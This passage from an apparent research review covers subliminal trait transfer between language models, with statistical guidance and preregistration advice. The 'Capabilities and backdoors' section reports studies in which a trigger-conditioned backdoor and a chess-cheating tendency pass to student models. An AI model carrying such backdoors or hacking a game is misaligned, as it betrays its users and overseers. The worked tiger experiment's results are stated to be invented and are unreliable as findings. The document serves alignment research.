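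Results also depend on when preferences are measured. Yanagisawa and colleagues saw preferences spike during training and then reverse, so a final score can miss a preference that was there earlier. Averaging over all of training creates a different problem for their claim that early penalties work better than late ones. In one experiment, students learned from maths solutions written in French and then answered questions in English. Averaged over training, ordinary students answered in French 74.6% of the time. With the penalty applied only in the last of three passes, the average was 39.1%. But the two unpenalised passes alone would contribute roughly 50 points if they resembled ordinary training, so a late penalty could remove the French completely and still score badly on this measure.

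Results also depend on which animals are tested. For Qwen2.5-7B, Yanagisawa and colleagues report an average rise of 9.1 points over twelve animals, but the median is about 0.3. Pandas, dragons, eagles and cats account for nearly all of the effect, and a study of those four alone would have found an average rise of 29 points. The same group compared penalty schedules on the three animals per model that had shown the strongest transfer. If they chose the animals using the same runs, some were selected partly by luck, and the penalties look more effective than they are.

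A list of animals for which preferences failed to transfer can also mislead. Cloud and colleagues reported that a preference for kangaroos doesn't pass to Qwen students, but it did in Feng's experiments at rank 1 with a tuned learning rate. A preference for leopards still didn't transfer reliably. Kim and Choi avoid the problem by reporting all 48 of their combinations, including those where nothing transferred.

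### Capabilities and backdoors

Animal preferences are easy to measure, but a one-sentence system prompt can produce them. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits that are harder to produce. They built a small neural network with random weights that turns four integers into four others. To create a teacher, they fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50,000 examples of the network's behaviour. Its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to ordinary instructions, and they filtered out any that contained digits or words from the task.

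A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for this text explained 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for the best linear formula. No pretraining text describes a network with freshly drawn random weights, so semantic priming can't explain the result, and subliminal learning through the weights is much more plausible. But the result depends on the training method. A student trained on the words the teacher sampled explained none of the variation, although it learned to answer with four integers every time, which the original model did in only 0.1% of cases.

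Letter counting also improved, and for this skill training on sampled text was enough. A student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1% after training on 11,000 everyday answers from a teacher skilled at counting, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. Accuracy reached 59.8% when teacher and student both trained LoRA only on the attention layers. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, barely improved after training on the Qwen teacher's answers.

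The backdoor experiment tested whether a student can learn both a behaviour and the condition that triggers it. The teacher answered in French if a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. After training on the teacher's probabilities for number lists, students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names. Three runs gave rates from 15.0% to 38.8%, so it is much clearer that the effect exists than how large it is. When training on sampled numbers instead, Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million lists and a steered teacher to produce the effect. The rate in that run reached 17.0% but had fallen to 8.5% two checkpoints later, so this result also depends on when training stops.

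They also steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where a model can win only by hacking the game. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games. The original model tried in 10.9% of games, and students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers tried in at most 7.3%.

These traits give some reason to doubt that students learn a single steering vector. Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on the random-network task and added it at one layer. On ordinary inputs, the vector did as well as the student, explaining 39% of the variation. On inputs halfway between the training integers, the vector explained 11% and the student explained 29%. A vector added at several layers might do better.

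More complex traits may also need a higher rank. When Feng and colleagues repeated the backdoor experiment, the backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and not at all under full fine-tuning. For letter counting, ranks 1 to 128 worked about equally well. Each experiment used a single teacher, so the best rank could reflect either the trait or the way that teacher learned it.

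## A worked design that tests all three mechanisms together

The illustrative experiment below combines the earlier tools in one design, with its settings fixed beforehand. Nobody has run it, and all its results are invented.

The trait is a preference for tigers, and the carrier is paraphrased sentences. Number lists wouldn't work here because they can't include praise, insults or other mentions of tigers. The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Blank and colleagues passed the same preference to this model through paraphrases and found a single direction that mediated it, which gives some reason to expect an effect.

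### The material

Each dataset starts from 1,000 sentences, of which 900 have nothing to do with animals. The other 100 come in four versions, which either praise tigers, insult them, mention them neutrally or describe something else, such as bridges. In the neutral version, someone picks the tiger at random, so the sentences give no reason to think the writer likes tigers. A teacher paraphrases every sentence ten times, which makes 10,000 training examples.

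The tiger-loving teacher gets the usual prompt ("You love tigers. You think about tigers all the time."). The neutral teacher gets the same prompt about teapots, so the two prompts match in length and emotional tone.

All three mechanisms can operate when the carrier contains open praise. Both teachers paraphrase the same praise, so a difference between their students must come from what the teachers added.

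### What the teacher adds

In the context condition, an untrained Llama reads 300 paraphrases before each test question. Boix-Adsera and Tessler showed that small choices of wording can add up, so the experimenters draw many different selections from each dataset. In the training conditions, a student trains on a whole dataset and then answers with none of it in context. The sentences about tigers are all praise, and the figures show how often the model names the tiger as its favourite animal:

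| How the text reaches the model | Tiger-loving teacher | Neutral teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In context, weights fixed | 25% | 24% | 1 |
| Training, Llama teachers | 48% | 27% | 21 |
| Training, Qwen teachers | 28% | 26% | 2 |
| Training, Llama teachers' text reworded by Gemma | 29% | 28% | 1 |

With 25 datasets per condition and a standard deviation of 10 points between datasets, the 95% interval extends about 5.7 points on either side of each difference. The experimenters agree beforehand to call an effect present if the interval excludes zero, too small to matter here if the whole interval lies within 8 points of zero, and undecided otherwise.

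The 21 points support weight-level subliminal learning. Priming and inference from the stated praise can't easily explain them, because both teachers paraphrased the same sentences. Slightly warmer praise from the tiger-loving teacher probably doesn't explain them either. A tiger-loving Qwen teacher would probably also make the praise warmer, but its text added only 2 points. Gemma's rewording should have kept any added warmth, yet the difference almost vanished. If those two rows had also shown about 20 points, the teacher would have been adding something that many models can learn from, which would count against subliminal learning.

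The context row suggests that the teacher's wording has little effect unless the student trains on it. This evidence is weaker because 300 paraphrases make up only 3% of a dataset.

The advantage of a shared base model is 21 − 2 = 19 points, with an interval from about 11 to 27. But Qwen might be bad at passing on this trait. Training Qwen students on the Qwen teachers' text would show whether the text contains any signal.

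### What the sentences add

The neutral Llama teacher wrote all the text for the next comparison, so a teacher's love of tigers can't affect it:

| Sentences about tigers | After training | In context |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 27% | 24% |
| Neutral mention | 19% | Not run |
| Insults | 11% | Not run |
| None | 9% | 8% |

After training, neutral mentions raise the rate by 19 − 9 = 10 points, which supports priming during training. The rates for praise and insults differ by 27 − 11 = 16 points. Priming alone would produce no difference between them, so the students must also have learned from the content of the sentences about tigers.

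Mentioning tigers raised the rate by 10 points and insulting them lowered it by 8, so the insult and no-mention conditions differ by only 2 points. Under the decision rule, that difference is too small to matter, so an experiment with only those two conditions would have missed both effects.

In context, praise raises the rate by 24 − 8 = 16 points. Llama may have inferred from the praise that it should favour tigers, or the word "tiger" may have primed the answer, and both explain the increase equally well. The results after training don't show which explanation is right, because priming can work differently in context.

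An extra condition that shows the insults in context would separate priming from inference. Priming predicts a rate of about 24% again. Inference predicts a rate below 8%, or about 2% if insults lower the log-odds as much as praise raises them. A rate in between would suggest that both mechanisms contribute.

### The mediation step

The next step looks for the route inside the student by which the tiger-loving teacher's text adds its 21 points. Each student of that teacher has a twin that trained on the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences, with the same training seed. The experimenters use five pairs to find a direction, namely the average difference between the twins' activations at one layer while they read requests for paraphrases. In the other 20 pairs, they give each twin the other's activation along that direction while it answers questions about animals:

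| Direction changed | Tiger-trained student | Neutral student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 27% |
| Tiger direction | 33% | 38% |
| Dolphin direction | 45% | 29% |
| Random direction | 47% | 27% |

Resetting the tiger direction removes 15 of the 21 points, or 71%. Giving the neutral student its twin's value adds 11 points, or 52%. The 4-point difference between these estimates is the interaction.

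The dolphin direction comes from five additional students of a dolphin-loving teacher and their neutral twins. Resetting it removes 3 points, so a small part of the tiger result may come from something that all "You love" prompts share. A lion would be a poor choice for this control because the lion direction might contain much of what is specific to tigers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* found that related traits tend to rise together.

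Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx0.016$ with the change that training caused. Exchanging the twins' values along such a direction would hardly alter the activations. So for the random control, the experimenters move the activation along the random direction as far as the tiger exchange moved it, to test whether any disturbance of that size would weaken the preference.

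They also ask the model to name its least favourite animal. When Blank and colleagues steered a model too strongly, it named the target animal even when asked this. If steering with the tiger direction also makes the model answer "tiger", the direction is making the model more likely to say the word rather than giving it a preference for tigers.

The mediation step can't show which mechanism produced the preference, because open praise might create the same direction as subliminal learning. The experimenters can check this by swapping the direction between students trained on the neutral teacher's praise and students that saw no sentences about tigers. If the direction also accounts for much of that 18-point difference, only the comparisons between datasets can distinguish the mechanisms.

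### How many datasets

The independent unit is the dataset, with one student trained on each. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between students trained on different datasets, and $\delta$ the smallest difference worth detecting. For a 5% two-sided test with 80% power, each condition needs

$$n=2(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2=2(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{10}{8}\right)^2\approx25.$$

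The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The number rises to 26 because the experimenters must estimate $\sigma$ from their own data.

Published studies commonly use three to ten seeds. Blank and colleagues used three for their main interventions, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) used five per condition, and Nief and colleagues generated six datasets for most experiments. With the same standard deviation of 10 points, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

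| Datasets per condition | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| 3 | 23 |
| 5 | 18 |
| 10 | 13 |
| 25 | 8 |

Three datasets are enough to detect the largest effects, such as the 66-point rise in cat answers that Blank's group measured in Qwen, but far too few to show that two conditions differ by 8 points. Van der Weijden and colleagues also ran five seeds, but all five used the same dataset for each trait, so they count as only one dataset for this purpose.

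A standard deviation of ten points may be too optimistic. Blank's group reports a 95% interval of 49.0% to 86.4% for the cat rate over six seeds, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that much variation in both conditions, $n$ rises to about 78 datasets per condition. Control students probably vary less, because their rates are closer to zero. If their standard deviation were 3 points, about 40 datasets per condition would be enough. A pilot should therefore estimate the variation in each condition separately.

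Twins can reduce this number. If their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the design needs $n(1-\rho)$ pairs, or about 13 when $\rho = 0.5$. Sharing random choices across conditions may raise the correlation. Tang and colleagues shared them in their synthetic lists by using the same random number wherever two conditions replaced the same position.

The comparison between Llama and Qwen teachers is a difference between two differences, so detecting an 8-point effect takes about 49 datasets per condition. Testing five comparisons at the 1% level each, to keep the overall risk of a false positive near 5%, raises the basic requirement from 25 datasets per condition to 37.

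The design has nine training conditions, so it needs 225 students, plus ten for the dolphin control. A complete run by Nief and colleagues, from generating number lists to testing the student, took just under an hour on one GPU. Paraphrases are longer than number lists, but the experiment would still be much smaller than that study, which had roughly 10,000 runs.

### What to fix in advance

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on choices that look harmless. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

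Experimenters studying trait transfer have similar freedom to choose their settings. In tests by Nief and colleagues, replacing the usual Qwen system prompt with one naming Claude raised the wolf rate from 20.8% to 65.6% and cut the cat rate from 39.0% to 0.7%. If an experimenter tries 20 independent settings and none has a real effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%.

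The experimenters should therefore publish a plan before they train the first student:

| Choice | Rule in this design |
|---|---|
| Traits | Tigers, with dolphins as the control, and no replacement if tigers fail to transfer |
| Settings | Exact model versions, full prompts, sampling temperature, LoRA rank, learning rate and number of passes |
| Outcome | Share of all answers that name the tiger, from 50 questions with 100 answers each |
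| Main comparison | Students of the tiger-loving and neutral Llama teachers |
| Sample size | 25 datasets per condition from a published list of seeds, with no additions |
| Exclusions | Only runs that crash, each replaced by the next seed on the list |

A pilot on separate datasets can help researchers choose the settings. Vaccaro recommends reporting how many prompts and models they tried. They should also use separate data to choose the layer for the mediation step. To remove a learned preference, Blank's group took the student's vector from layer 10 when the preference was learned from number lists, layer 8 for code and layer 28 for paraphrases. The layer varied so much that an unrestricted search over layers could easily exaggerate the mediated share.

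The outcome counts all answers, including invalid ones, because training can change how often a student gives a valid answer. Van der Weijden's Qwen students of animal-loving teachers gave valid answers only about half the time. If such a student named the tiger in 20% of all its answers, dropping the invalid ones would raise its score to about 40%. The plan also needs a rule for answers such as "tiger shark", which a search for "tiger" would count.

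*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) advises researchers to set a maximum rate of invalid output and drop any model that exceeds it. This rule makes sense for choosing a base model, but applying it to individual students would be a mistake. Training on the trait teacher's text may cause the invalid answers, so the rule could remove the students most affected by the treatment.

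A filter can also remove more of one teacher's data than another's. In the code data for *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, an AI judge removed about 11% of the cat-loving teacher's examples, 3% of the pegasus-loving teacher's and none of the control's. To keep the two teachers' datasets matched, this design keeps a sentence only if both teachers' paraphrases of it pass the filter.

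Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents experimenters from adding students until a result becomes significant. Before taking any measurements, for example, *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of software that classifies conflicts between Chinese laws, registered 18 seeds, the decision rule and a promise not to extend the experiment.

Thomas and colleagues go further and run the registered experiment on the first suitable model released afterwards, so nobody could have tuned the settings for it. In their test, seven configurations had produced a false result on the previous model, but only one did so on the new model. Successfully repeating the tiger experiment on a new model would be strong evidence, but a failure would be harder to interpret because some models barely acquire traits this way even when the effect is real in others.
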